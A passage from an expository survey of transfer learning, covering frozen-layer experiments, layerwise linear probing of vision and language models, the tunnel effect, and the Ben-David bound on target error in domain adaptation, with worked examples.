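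Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition Based on Deep CNNs*, changed both the task and the domain. They classified three types of ship in satellite radar images, using 300 images for training and 346 for testing. Their network, which combined AlexNet's convolutional layers with a new classifier, reached 84.4% accuracy when trained from scratch. The table gives its accuracy when the first layers came from a network trained on something else and stayed frozen.

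| Source of the frozen layers | conv1 | conv1–2 | conv1–3 | conv1–4 | conv1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.0% | 85.8% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 77.7% |
| Radar images of landscapes | 89.7% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| Radar images of military vehicles | 90.2% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 85.1% |

The first layer transferred well even from ordinary photographs. Beyond it, the ImageNet features transferred much less well than the radar features, and freezing all five ImageNet layers gave clearly worse results than training from scratch. In Huang and colleagues' version of the BnB control, accuracy barely changed with the number of frozen layers, so they ignored co-adaptation. The comparison suggests that a change of domain can make features specific as early as the second layer, where transfer between the ImageNet halves had caused no loss.

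The difference between 84.7% and 84.4% is one test image, so the two results are effectively the same. The baseline is also weak. Yosinski and colleagues compared frozen features with a network trained on 645,000 images of the target task, but the baseline here was trained on only 300. Partly specific features can easily beat a network trained on so few images, so "general" in this experiment means only that the features do better than that network.

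A similar pattern appears in brain imaging. In *On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding* (2022), a network first learned to reconstruct brain scans and then to classify them. Freezing two to four of its five convolutional layers did not lower classification accuracy, but freezing all five lowered it from 86% to 80%. Reconstruction and classification appear to need different features only in the last convolutional layer.

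### Do medical images reuse ImageNet features?

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfusion* that ImageNet pretraining helped surprisingly little with medical images, although the early layers of an ImageNet network should help if they are general. One task was to detect a diabetic eye disease from about 250,000 photographs of retinas, scored by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A ResNet-50 reached 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. Small convolutional networks, down to a twentieth of the size, reached 95.7% to 96.2% and gained nothing from pretraining. With only 5,000 training images, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a smaller network only from 93.6% to 93.9%. On small datasets, a good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from compensating for a network that is too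 large.

Pretrained networks did learn faster, and Raghu and colleagues looked for the reason. They drew random weights for each layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights, which destroyed every learned feature and kept only the scale of the weights. This initialization still sped up training considerably. With 10,000 images, it reached an AUC of 94.4%, compared with 93.3% from ordinary random weights and 94.8% from the ImageNet weights.

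Next they copied only the first few blocks of the pretrained network, gave the rest random weights, and trained the whole network. Most of the gain in training speed came from the lowest layers, with conv1 contributing the largest share. Mathematically generated edge filters in conv1 worked just as well as the learned ones. But with 5,000 images, copying conv1 alone raised the final AUC only from 92.2% to 92.9%, compared with 94.6% from copying everything.

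Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's outputs before and after training on the medical task, and found meaningful reuse only in the lowest two stages of the network. But the lowest layers of a large network hardly change in training even when they start from random weights, so a layer that stays the same may simply have had no need to change. Edge filters also turned out to be less universal than they had seemed. One of the small networks didn't learn them when it trained on retinal images from scratch, and it erased some of those it had from ImageNet pretraining.

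Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, used a different method to separate features from simpler properties of the data. They cut the target images into square blocks, shuffled the blocks, and compared a ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights with one started from random weights. Smaller blocks leave less for the pretrained features to detect, and one-pixel blocks leave only the collection of pixel values, with no shapes or textures.

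On photographs and clip art, pretraining's accuracy advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from reused features. It did not shrink this way on simple line drawings, so something else was helping there. The pretrained network learned at about the same speed at every block size, while the network trained from random weights slowed drastically as the blocks got smaller. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the benefits of transfer come from both reused features and low-level statistics of the data, and that the statistics matter especially for speed.

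They also tested the general-to-specific order without freezing any layers. For a network fine-tuned on chest X-rays, they measured how similar each layer's outputs were to those of the ImageNet network it came from, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling. The similarity fell with each block, from 0.62 at conv1 to 0.05 at the last block. They also perturbed the weights of one part of the network at a time and found that the higher parts tolerated less change. Both results are consistent with the layer order Yosinski and colleagues found. However, some of the change in the upper layers may only reflect changes in the layers below them.

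The disagreement over medical images comes mostly from differences in data and architecture. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with five datasets and four architectures, including DeiT-S, a vision transformer. They started each network from ordinary random weights, random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones, or the full ImageNet weights, then fine-tuned the whole network.

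| Network and task | Random weights | Pretrained scale only | Full ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions (recall) | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| DeiT-S, skin lesions (recall) | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| DeiT-S, chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |

The learned features hardly matter for ResNet-50 on more than 200,000 chest X-rays, as Raghu and colleagues had found, but they matter a great deal on about 25,000 pictures of skin lesions, which look more like ImageNet photographs. The transformer needs them on both datasets. Convolutional layers are built to treat nearby pixels as related, whereas a transformer has to learn this from data, and even the largest medical datasets may be too small for that.

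### Repeats on transformers

The pattern across layers also differs in transformers. Matsoukas and colleagues copied the first n blocks of each pretrained network and gave the rest random weights with the pretrained scale. In ResNet-50 on small datasets, every additional block helped a little. In DeiT-S, nearly all of the gain came from the first few blocks, and a version with only its first 5 blocks did about as well as the full network of 12. Because they trained all the weights, the experiment shows which layers are good starting points but not which could stay frozen.

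Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, did the same with BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They kept its first k layers, gave the rest random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network to judge sentiment, grammar, or whether a sentence answers a question. In most cases, the early layers contributed a larger share of the total gain when there was more training data, presumably because a large dataset is enough to relearn the later layers. Almost only the first four layers mattered for judging answers to questions, whereas losing the middle layers did the most harm to sentiment. Linear probes on the first six layers scored near chance on every task, yet keeping just those layers gave large gains, so they must have been useful for what the network could build on them during fine-tuning.

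They also shuffled the order of BERT's pretrained layers before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled network performed only slightly better than one with random weights. Each layer was intact, so most of the value of pretraining must lie in how the layers work together. This is related to fragile co-adaptation but more severe, because BnB+ recovered when all its layers could train and the shuffled BERT did not. The amount of data may account for some of the difference, since BERT had 5,000 training examples and BnB+ had 645,000.

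*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) contains a more direct counterpart. It uses two versions of a French language model, one trained to fill in missing words and the other to predict the next word. Replacing the first model's low layers with the second's gave worse features than either model had on its own. This is a harsher test than BnB because the layers above the cut were not retrained.

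*IRIS* (2026) varies how many of a vision transformer's first blocks stay frozen while all the later ones are adapted to nine tasks. The best place to start adapting was about a quarter of the way up for DINOv3 and a tenth for AIMv2, roughly in line with AlexNet, where two of the eight layers were general. This freezes far fewer layers than the common practice of training only the head.

The opposite arrangement can suit language models. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) recommends freezing the deep layers and training the shallow ones when an existing model continues its pretraining on new text. This need not contradict the 2014 result, because the task is still to predict text and only the kind of text changes. That is closer to a change of domain than to the change of classes that Yosinski and colleagues studied.

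People also freeze layers to protect a network's existing abilities, assuming that training fewer layers does less damage. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) tests this assumption on four object detectors, which can lose the ability to find other objects after being adapted to a narrow set. In three of seven series, training the most layers did not cause the greatest damage. For RF-DETR, one of the detectors, the damage peaked at an intermediate depth on both datasets. This resembles the loss Yosinski and colleagues found when they cut AlexNet in the middle, though the detectors may be losing accuracy for a different reason.

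## Probing each layer of today's networks

A researcher trains a linear probe on the frozen features of each layer in turn, using labelled data for the new task, and plots accuracy against depth. The layers above the probe aren't used, so lost co-adaptation can't lower the score. Probing therefore doesn't need the BnB control, which Yosinski and colleagues needed to distinguish the effect of specific features from that of lost co-adaptation when they froze the first n layers of a network and retrained the rest.

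Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, write the features of layer l as

rₗ(x) = (fₗ ∘ … ∘ f₁)(x),

and the probe as Wₗrₗ(x) + bₗ. Training changes only the matrix Wₗ and the offsets bₗ. For 10 classes and 1,024 features that is 10,250 numbers, and with the usual loss and a small penalty on large weights the problem has a single best solution, which a standard solver can find. A transformer has a separate list of features for every word or image patch, so researchers usually average these lists into one before they train the probe.

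A probe measures what a linear classifier can read from a layer, which may be less than the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so a higher layer can't hold more information about an image than a lower one. When accuracy rises with depth, the layers are putting the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. When it falls, they have discarded some of the information or made it harder to read.

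A low probe score near the input doesn't show that a layer is specific to its original training. AlexNet's edge detectors are general, but a weighted sum of edge strengths can't recognise a mug. The first six layers of BERT were valuable for fine-tuning even though probes on them scored near chance. Probing is more informative about late layers. If accuracy on a new task peaks and then falls before the end of the network, the last layers have become specific to the original training. Researchers disagreed in 2025 about when this happens. Below, "final layer" means the last layer before the head.

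### Language models and vision models

Features are often taken from a language model's final layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by comparing features from every layer on 32 text tasks, such as classification and clustering. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next word; Mamba, which processes text without a transformer's attention; and BERT. On nearly every task, some middle layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

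They then probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the final layer in four of them: a ViT trained on labels, DINOv2, MAE and BEiT. The last two learn by filling in hidden parts of images. The fifth model, AIM, was most accurate in its middle layers. It predicts the patches of an image one after another, much as Pythia predicts words. Skean and colleagues concluded that this sequential training, called autoregressive, produces strong middle layers for both text and images.

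To see what happens in those layers, they measured how spread out the features are. Let Z be a matrix with one row of features per word of a text, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which measure how much the rows vary in each direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives proportions pᵢ, and the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If every word's features point in the same direction, one proportion is 1 and the entropy S is 0. If they spread evenly over r directions, S is log r. In Pythia, the entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and AIM showed a similar dip. BERT's entropy stayed high in all layers.

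BERT counts against the conclusion, because it isn't autoregressive and its middle layers still outperform its final one. The vision evidence was also limited to one model that was an exception and one dataset, ImageNet, which many vision models are trained on.

### Middle layers in vision

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found strong features in the middle layers of a non-autoregressive vision model. They froze their largest model, which has 1.9 billion weights and was trained to match images to captions, and tested each layer on classification, object detection, depth estimation, tracking, and answering questions about images through a language model. On several of these tasks, middle layers matched or came close to the best specialised models, which were AIMv2 for language tasks and DINOv2 for spatial ones.

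Most of this ability was gone by the final layer, which did especially badly at locating objects through a language model. The decline was smaller for tasks that resemble matching images to captions. Bolya and colleagues concluded that the model learns general features but doesn't output them. In a smaller version of the model, they estimated that the last six layers act as a decoder, which turns general features into one summary of the image for comparison with a caption. That summary needs little information about exactly where each object is.

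Improving the training procedure widened the gap in object detection between the best layer and the final layer. Several changes together raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points, while the final layer stopped improving after the first change. Two of the changes, a larger batch size and a different optimiser, helped the model match captions but didn't improve the best layer's detection score.

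In these tests, Bolya and colleagues trained a small transformer block on the frozen features for classification and a whole detection network for detection, instead of using linear probes. The results show what a trained decoder can extract from each layer. The tests also changed the task much more than the images, since detecting objects is a different problem from choosing a caption.

Uselis and Oh kept the classes the same but changed the data, using nine datasets with shifts such as noise, drawings in place of photographs, and different proportions of groups. They probed networks already trained on the unshifted data. On the group datasets, they reported accuracy for the worst-performing group. In one setting, they trained the probes only on in-distribution data. On CelebA, where the label is hair colour and gender is a misleading clue, a probe on the final layer of a ResNet-50 reached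 56.0%, and one on the best earlier layer reached 82.0%. On Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the kind of bird, the final layer reached 79.4% and the best earlier layer 87.1%.

Such a gap can arise because the final layer has lost the useful features, or because it still has them but the probe relies on the misleading ones. Uselis and Oh's other setting, where the probes trained on shifted data, helps to tell these cases apart. On Waterbirds the gap nearly vanished (93.9% for the final layer and 94.0% for the one below it), so the final layer had kept the features of the birds. On MultiCelebA, which has several misleading attributes, the best earlier layer stayed 6.3 points ahead even with plenty of shifted data, so some useful information was probably missing from the final layer or hard to read there.

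Earlier layers had a much larger advantage over the final layer in ResNets than in vision transformers. With plenty of shifted training data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final one by 16.8 points on coloured handwritten digits and by 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10. In the transformers the gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 the best earlier layer was 0.2 points worse than the final one. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled validation data from the shifted distribution, a common practice in this field. Someone with no labelled target data couldn't choose the layer this way, even when the probes train only on source data.

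To explain the gains, they measured how far each layer separates a group's test images from its training images. For a group g, the score is

sensₗ = |1 − dist(trainₘ, testₘ) / dist(trainₘ, trainₘ)|, with m = g,

where dist is the mean squared distance between two sets of features at layer l. If training images of blond men are 10 apart on average and test images are 14 from them, the score is 0.4. For minority groups it was highest in the final layer. This probably reflects memorisation more than shift, because only the proportions of the groups change in CelebA, and the test images of blond men look like the training ones. A network can memorise a small group's training images and give them features that new images of the same group don't get.

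### Distribution shift as the common factor

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (March 2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues proposed that distribution shift explains why the results for vision disagreed. They pointed out that the four models whose final layer Skean and colleagues had found best were all pretrained on data that included ImageNet. That experiment therefore tested the models on images like those in their pretraining data, where there is little reason for late features to fail.

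One study took a ViT with 86 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet-21k (the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 classes), and probed each layer on 11 other datasets. On flower photographs and clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy stayed high in the late layers. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise or reduced contrast, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. The study then fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and probed it again. This time, accuracy rose up to the final layer on every dataset.

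Nobody can directly measure how far a new dataset is from a network's pretraining data, so Odonnat and colleagues ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning and took lower accuracy as a sign of a larger shift. This proxy is rough because noise also destroys part of the image, which lowers accuracy for any network, even one trained on noisy images from the start. The decline in the late layers disappears after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning adapts the network to new images and new classes at the same time, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the decline. Either way, the decline depends on the pair of tasks and data, as specificity did in the AlexNet experiments.

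### Eight positions inside each block

The largest study of the question, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026), trained more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision models and 9 language models. Most earlier studies had probed only the output of each transformer block, although a block computes several intermediate results first. The March study had already probed eight of these in its single ViT, and the November study did so in all 24 models.

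A block first normalises its input and passes it through attention, which mixes information between patches or words. It adds the result to the original input and normalises the sum. A feedforward network then multiplies the features by a matrix that usually widens them, for example from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, applies a non-linear function (the activation), and narrows them back with a second matrix. The block adds the network's output to the earlier sum. For each position within a block, the table gives the share of the 270 combinations of vision model and dataset in which that position was best, regardless of the block's depth.

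| Position in the block | Share of best results |
|---|---|
| First normalisation | 6.3% |
| Attention | 7.4% |
| First addition | 3.7% |
| Second normalisation | 9.3% |
| Widening matrix | 0.4% |
| Activation | 64.8% |
| Narrowing matrix | 2.2% |
| Second addition (the block's output) | 5.9% |

The 15 vision models came from four families: ViTs trained on labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels from altered copies of images, and the autoregressive AIMv2. They ranged from 22 million to 7 billion weights, and Odonnat and colleagues tested each on 18 datasets. For every position they subtracted the accuracy of the usual choice, the final block's output:

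g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(final block, output),

where ℓ is the depth and m the position within the block. The largest value of g over all ℓ and m is the "oracle" gain.

The oracle gain is an upper bound, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best position by its accuracy on the test data. A model with 24 blocks has 192 positions, and the highest of 192 slightly noisy scores will usually beat the baseline a little even if no position is better. On a test set of only 2,000 low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, the oracle gain of DINOv2 with 307 million weights was 0.4 points, or eight images.

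Across all 18 datasets, the average oracle gain for the 307-million-weight models was 4.4 points for the ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.8 for AIMv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. Changing only the depth while still reading the block's output recovered 31.9% of the oracle gain on average. Always reading the final block's activation, which needs no search, recovered 41.9%, and reading the activation at its best depth recovered 78.1%. The final block's activation was the most common best position, so many of the useful features that seem to be missing at the end of the network are still there just before the last matrix narrows them.

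Width alone doesn't explain the activation's advantage, because the output of the widening matrix has just as many features but did worse than the usual baseline. The fixed rule improved 63.7% of the 270 combinations, but it lowered the average accuracy of the smallest ViT from 61.8% to 55.2%. In that model, activations from the middle blocks worked well, but those from the last block worked poorly.

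The ViT's gains may also be large because its baseline is weaker than it would be in ordinary use. A ViT makes its training predictions from an extra token that collects information about the whole image. Odonnat and colleagues left out that token and averaged the patch features so that they could treat all models alike. Training does not directly optimize the patch features at the end of the last block to predict the labels.

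### Transfer difficulty, corruption and scale

Odonnat and colleagues defined a dataset's transfer difficulty as the mean error of the usual final-layer probe over all 15 vision models. Harder datasets tended to have larger oracle gains, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 across the 18 datasets. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and a value of 1 would mean that ranking the datasets by difficulty and by gain gave the same order.

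Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined. A model that already gets 99.6% of flowers right can gain at most 0.4 points, while one that gets 60% of simple sketches right can gain up to 40. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, the gains follow difficulty much less closely. For DINOv2 with 307 million weights, the best position removed about 38% of the errors on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that is among the easiest. It removed 21% on Quickdraw, which contains rough sketches, and only 6% on RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells and is the hardest set. EuroSAT also shows that a dataset can look very unlike ordinary photographs and still be easy to classify.

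A test on corrupted images gives cleaner evidence about shift. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on normal CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with five kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, at three strengths. The classes, labels and training data stayed the same. As the corruption got stronger, the oracle gain grew and the best depth moved towards the input. This supports the account from March that late layers degrade more when the images shift. However, the best depths were still chosen on test data, and the test covers only corruption of small images, which is one kind of input-level shift.

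The gains were smaller in models with more pretraining. The table orders the four families by pretraining scale, which Odonnat and colleagues measured as the number of image patches and other tokens the models processed. The last column gives the share of errors that the best position removed.

| Family | Images seen | Tokens seen | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1.3 billion | 0.25 trillion | 15.7% |
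| DINOv2 | 1.9 billion | 1.75 trillion | 12.1% |
| AIMv2 | 12.3 billion | 3.15 trillion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | 4.1 billion | 3.90 trillion | 7.6% |

A plausible reason is that a model trained on more varied images is more likely to have seen something like the new data, so its late layers face less shift. But the result is observational and covers only four families, which, as Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge, also differ in training method, architecture and data quality. The order also depends on how one counts images, since AIMv2 saw three times as many as DINOv3 and still had the larger gain. Within a family, model size made no significant difference, though with three or four sizes per family the test could have missed a modest effect.

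### Language models

Odonnat and colleagues probed nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion weights each, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. The best depth was between 50% and 70% of the way up in all nine models, close to 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in the other two families. In eight of the nine, the best position to probe was the second normalisation. The depth results agree with Skean and colleagues' finding about the middle layers, but come from newer models and a different set of tasks.

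The oracle gain was modest, between 2.0 and 4.1 points, and most of it depended on the position within the block. Reading the ordinary block output at 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, about half a point on average. Reading the second normalisation at the same depth improved all nine models, by 2.4 points on average, and recovered 86% of the oracle gain.

That recovery figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth and the second normalisation after looking at the same models and tasks. The advantage of the normalised features may also come partly from the probe. In the vision experiments, they rescaled every feature to the same variance before fitting the probe. For text, they followed the benchmark's standard procedure, which does not rescale features and limits the solver to 100 steps. A solver can do badly when features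 differ greatly in size, and normalisation layers reduce such differences.

Averaging also obscures differences between text tasks, and no single layer of these models is best for all of them. Compared with the final output, the second normalisation at 60% depth scored 2.2 points lower on sorting tweets by topic and 2.7 points lower on detecting sarcasm in Korean, but 10.9 points higher on judging sentiment in a set of Polish reviews.

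### Why late layers lose useful features

One explanation is that late layers compress. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on small images and probed every layer on the original task. They found that the lower layers, the extractor, build features that a linear classifier can separate, while the upper layers, the tunnel, hardly improve accuracy. They placed the tunnel's start at the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this was layer 7 in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and layer 20 in a 34-layer ResNet.

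Inside the tunnel, the features of each class contract towards their average, and the averages of different classes move apart. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this by the numerical rank, the number of directions in which the features still vary noticeably. In the simpler networks, the rank fell to about the number of classes. A classifier for ten kinds of object needs only about ten directions, and the training loss does little to preserve others. Once all mugs have nearly the same features, no probe can distinguish a red mug from a blue one, though the head can still distinguish mugs from staplers.

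To test the effect on new data, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases the best layer was the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy fell along with the rank through the tunnel. Deeper networks had longer tunnels, because the extractor stayed about the same length. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel and delayed the fall in accuracy, whereas training on more images of the same number of classes left its length unchanged. The tunnel's trained weights still mattered, because resetting them to their starting values lowered the network's accuracy considerably.

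These networks were small and trained on 10 to 100 classes, so they are a rough guide to models trained on billions of images. Later probing results are consistent with parts of the account. Odonnat and colleagues noted in November that compression in late layers fits their finding that the best layer is earlier under corruption. In their vision models, the best position was most often in the final block, which the effect of the number of classes may also help explain. Pretraining on very varied images encourages a network to keep many features, which should shorten the tunnel. Nobody has tested that link directly in these models.

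Compression means something different in the language results. Skean and colleagues measured how much the words within one text differ from each other, and Pythia's features were most useful around the depth where that difference shrank. Masarczyk and colleagues measured how much images differ from each other, and accuracy on new classes fell as that difference shrank. The two findings are compatible because merging the words of a text into a common summary can help classify the text, while merging different images removes the information that a new task needs.

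Another explanation is that the training loss mostly shapes the last layers. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained on ImageNet with different loss functions. Many of the alternatives gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard loss, but their frozen features transferred substantially worse to other tasks. A layer-by-layer comparison found that the networks' features differed only in the last few layers. Losses that pushed the classes further apart led to both higher ImageNet accuracy and worse transfer.

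This fits the tunnel account, since a tunnel pushes classes apart, and it also covers models trained without classes. The last six layers of Bolya and colleagues' smaller model appear to be specialized for matching captions, in the same way that a classifier's last layers are specialized for predicting its labels. Training to predict the next word should similarly specialize a language model's top layers, which may be why its best features for classifying whole texts are in lower layers.

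In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the loss functions, just as it removed the late decline in the ViT. A final layer whose frozen features transfer poorly can therefore still be a good starting point for training. Bolya and colleagues applied this in a method they call alignment tuning, which trains the end of the network to output features that its middle layers have already learned. For spatial tasks, they copied the features from a frozen version of the same model, with some help from a separate segmentation model. The resulting model set a new record for object detection on COCO, a standard benchmark.

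## Why matching two domains can lower target error, and when it cannot

If a network is trained on Amazon pictures, measuring its error on webcam pictures requires labels for them. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an upper bound on this error. Researchers often cite the bound to justify training a network until its source and target features look alike. The bound is correct, but it doesn't fully justify this training, which can increase a term in the bound that can't be estimated without target labels.

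### The bound and its three terms

The bound applies to problems with two classes, 0 and 1. Let H be a set of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on some features. For a classifier h in H, ε_S(h) is the fraction of source examples it gets wrong, and ε_T(h) the fraction of target examples. For two classifiers h and h′ in H, ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) are the fractions of source and target examples on which they disagree, which can be counted without labels.

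The divergence between the domains is

d = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of classifiers in H. It resembles the distance that the proxy A-distance approximates, but it uses the disagreement of two classifiers where that distance uses the output of one. The ideal joint classifier h* is the member of H with the smallest total error on the two domains, and λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is the ideal joint error. Then, for every h in H,

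ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ.

The proof has three steps:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), because wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + d/2, by the definition of d.
3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

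Labelled source data give an estimate of the first term, and unlabelled images from both domains give an estimate of the second, usually through a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. Estimating the third term, λ, requires target labels, because two target domains can contain the same images with different labels. Ben-David and colleagues remarked that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews of different products, they treated λ as negligible, since a classifier that relies on positive and negative words should work for any product.

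A large λ means that no single classifier in H does well on both domains. CIFAR-Flip, where every label changes, is an extreme case, because any classifier's errors on the two domains add up to at least 1. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the best classifier changes substantially between domains, methods that ignore which domain an image comes from are suboptimal.

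### An example with numbers

Suppose a single number x describes each image. Source values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target values between 0.2 and 1.2. The true label is 1 when x is above 0.5 in the source and above 0.6 in the target. H contains the classifiers that output 1 when x is above some threshold.

Two such classifiers disagree on the values between their thresholds, so d depends on the interval whose share of the data differs most between the two domains. The interval from 0 to 0.2 contains 20% of the source and none of the target, and no interval differs more, so d/2 = 0.2. For any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, the source and target errors add up to 0.1, the lowest possible sum, so λ = 0.1. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 makes no source errors, so its target error is at most 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Its actual target error is 0.1.

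If the target values instead lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 above 1.2, the domains no longer overlap, so d/2 = 1. The best joint threshold is still 0.5, which labels every target point 1 and is wrong on 20% of them, so λ = 0.2. The bound is 0 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The classifier's true target error is only 0.2.

Deep networks are usually closer to the second case. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the maximum in d becomes meaningless when H is too large, which is common for deep networks. A rich enough set of classifiers can separate almost any two domains. For example, the second term would be about 0.9 with the fine-tuned DINOv2 that could tell enlarged pictures from their originals.

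Ben-David and colleagues had too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, so they didn't use it to predict error rates. But they found that an estimate of the divergence between domains correlated with the accuracy lost when they trained on reviews of one kind of product and tested on another. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what affects target error than for guaranteeing a limit on it.

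### From the bound to feature matching

Split a network into feature layers g and a head h, and apply the bound to the features g(x) instead of the images. The first two terms are now things that training can reduce, which suggests minimising

source loss + α · distance(source features, target features),

where α sets how much the distance counts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already described a good feature representation as crucial to adaptation in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, a forerunner of the 2010 work. Long and colleagues cite the 2010 bound as the motivation for their method, which uses the maximum mean discrepancy as the distance.

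The bound holds for any fixed g, but λ is now the total error of the best head on g's features, so it can change whenever training changes g. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved that going from inputs to features cannot increase the divergence or decrease λ. Fixing g restricts the choice to classifiers that use its features. This smaller set has fewer pairs that could disagree, and its best classifier can't have lower total error than the best in the larger set. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, point out that reducing the bound's first two terms during training can increase the third, λ, by an arbitrary amount.

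The choice of layer to match can affect both the divergence and λ. In a network with fixed weights, a higher layer has fewer layers above it, so when both quantities are measured over the classifiers those remaining layers can form, the divergence cannot increase with depth and λ cannot decrease. The finding that AlexNet's features make datasets easier to tell apart is consistent with this, because Tommasi and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of feature, so their set of classifiers did not shrink with depth.

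If g mapped every image to the same point, the two domains' features would match perfectly, but no head could do better than guessing. This failure is easy to notice because the source error would also be high. It is harder to tell whether matched features and a low source error are together enough for a low target error.

### Perfect matching with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) shows with a one-dimensional example that matched features and low source error do not guarantee low target error. Source values are uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −1/2. Target values are uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right on both domains, so λ, the lowest combined error a single classifier can reach on the two domains, is 0 on the raw inputs.

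Let g add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value. Both domains are now uniform on [0, 1], so every measure of distance between them is zero. In the source, the label is 1 above 1/2, and in the target it is 1 below 1/2. The source value −0.2, with label 1, and the target value 1.8, with label 0, both become 0.8. Whatever a head outputs at 0.8 is wrong in one of the two domains, and the same is true at every other point. Hence

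ε_S + ε_T = 1 for every classifier.

A head with no source errors misclassifies every target example. The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but it no longer limits the target error.

These domains can also be matched well. Let g send each target value x to 2 − x, which flips the target as well as moving it. The features are again uniform on [0, 1], but the label is now 1 above 1/2 in both domains, so one head can classify every point correctly. The source error and the distance are zero for both versions of g, so minimizing the training objective does not favor the right one.

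Johansson and colleagues give a similar example in which the labelling rule is the same in both domains. Each image has two attributes, and the label depends only on the second. The attributes always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A network that keeps only the first attribute can classify the source perfectly by reversing its sign. Because each attribute has the same distribution in both domains, the network's features also match, but it misclassifies every target image. This is a case of spurious correlation, where the first attribute could be the background of a photograph and the second the object.

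Covariate shift, the assumption that the labelling rule P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, is therefore not enough, because it can hold for images and fail for features. When g gives several images the same features, the label probability for those features is an average over the images, weighted by how common each image is in the domain, so it can differ between domains. Johansson and colleagues credit earlier work by Ben-David with proving that covariate shift and a small divergence don't suffice on their own. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examine which assumptions about the two domains adaptation needs.

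### Different label proportions

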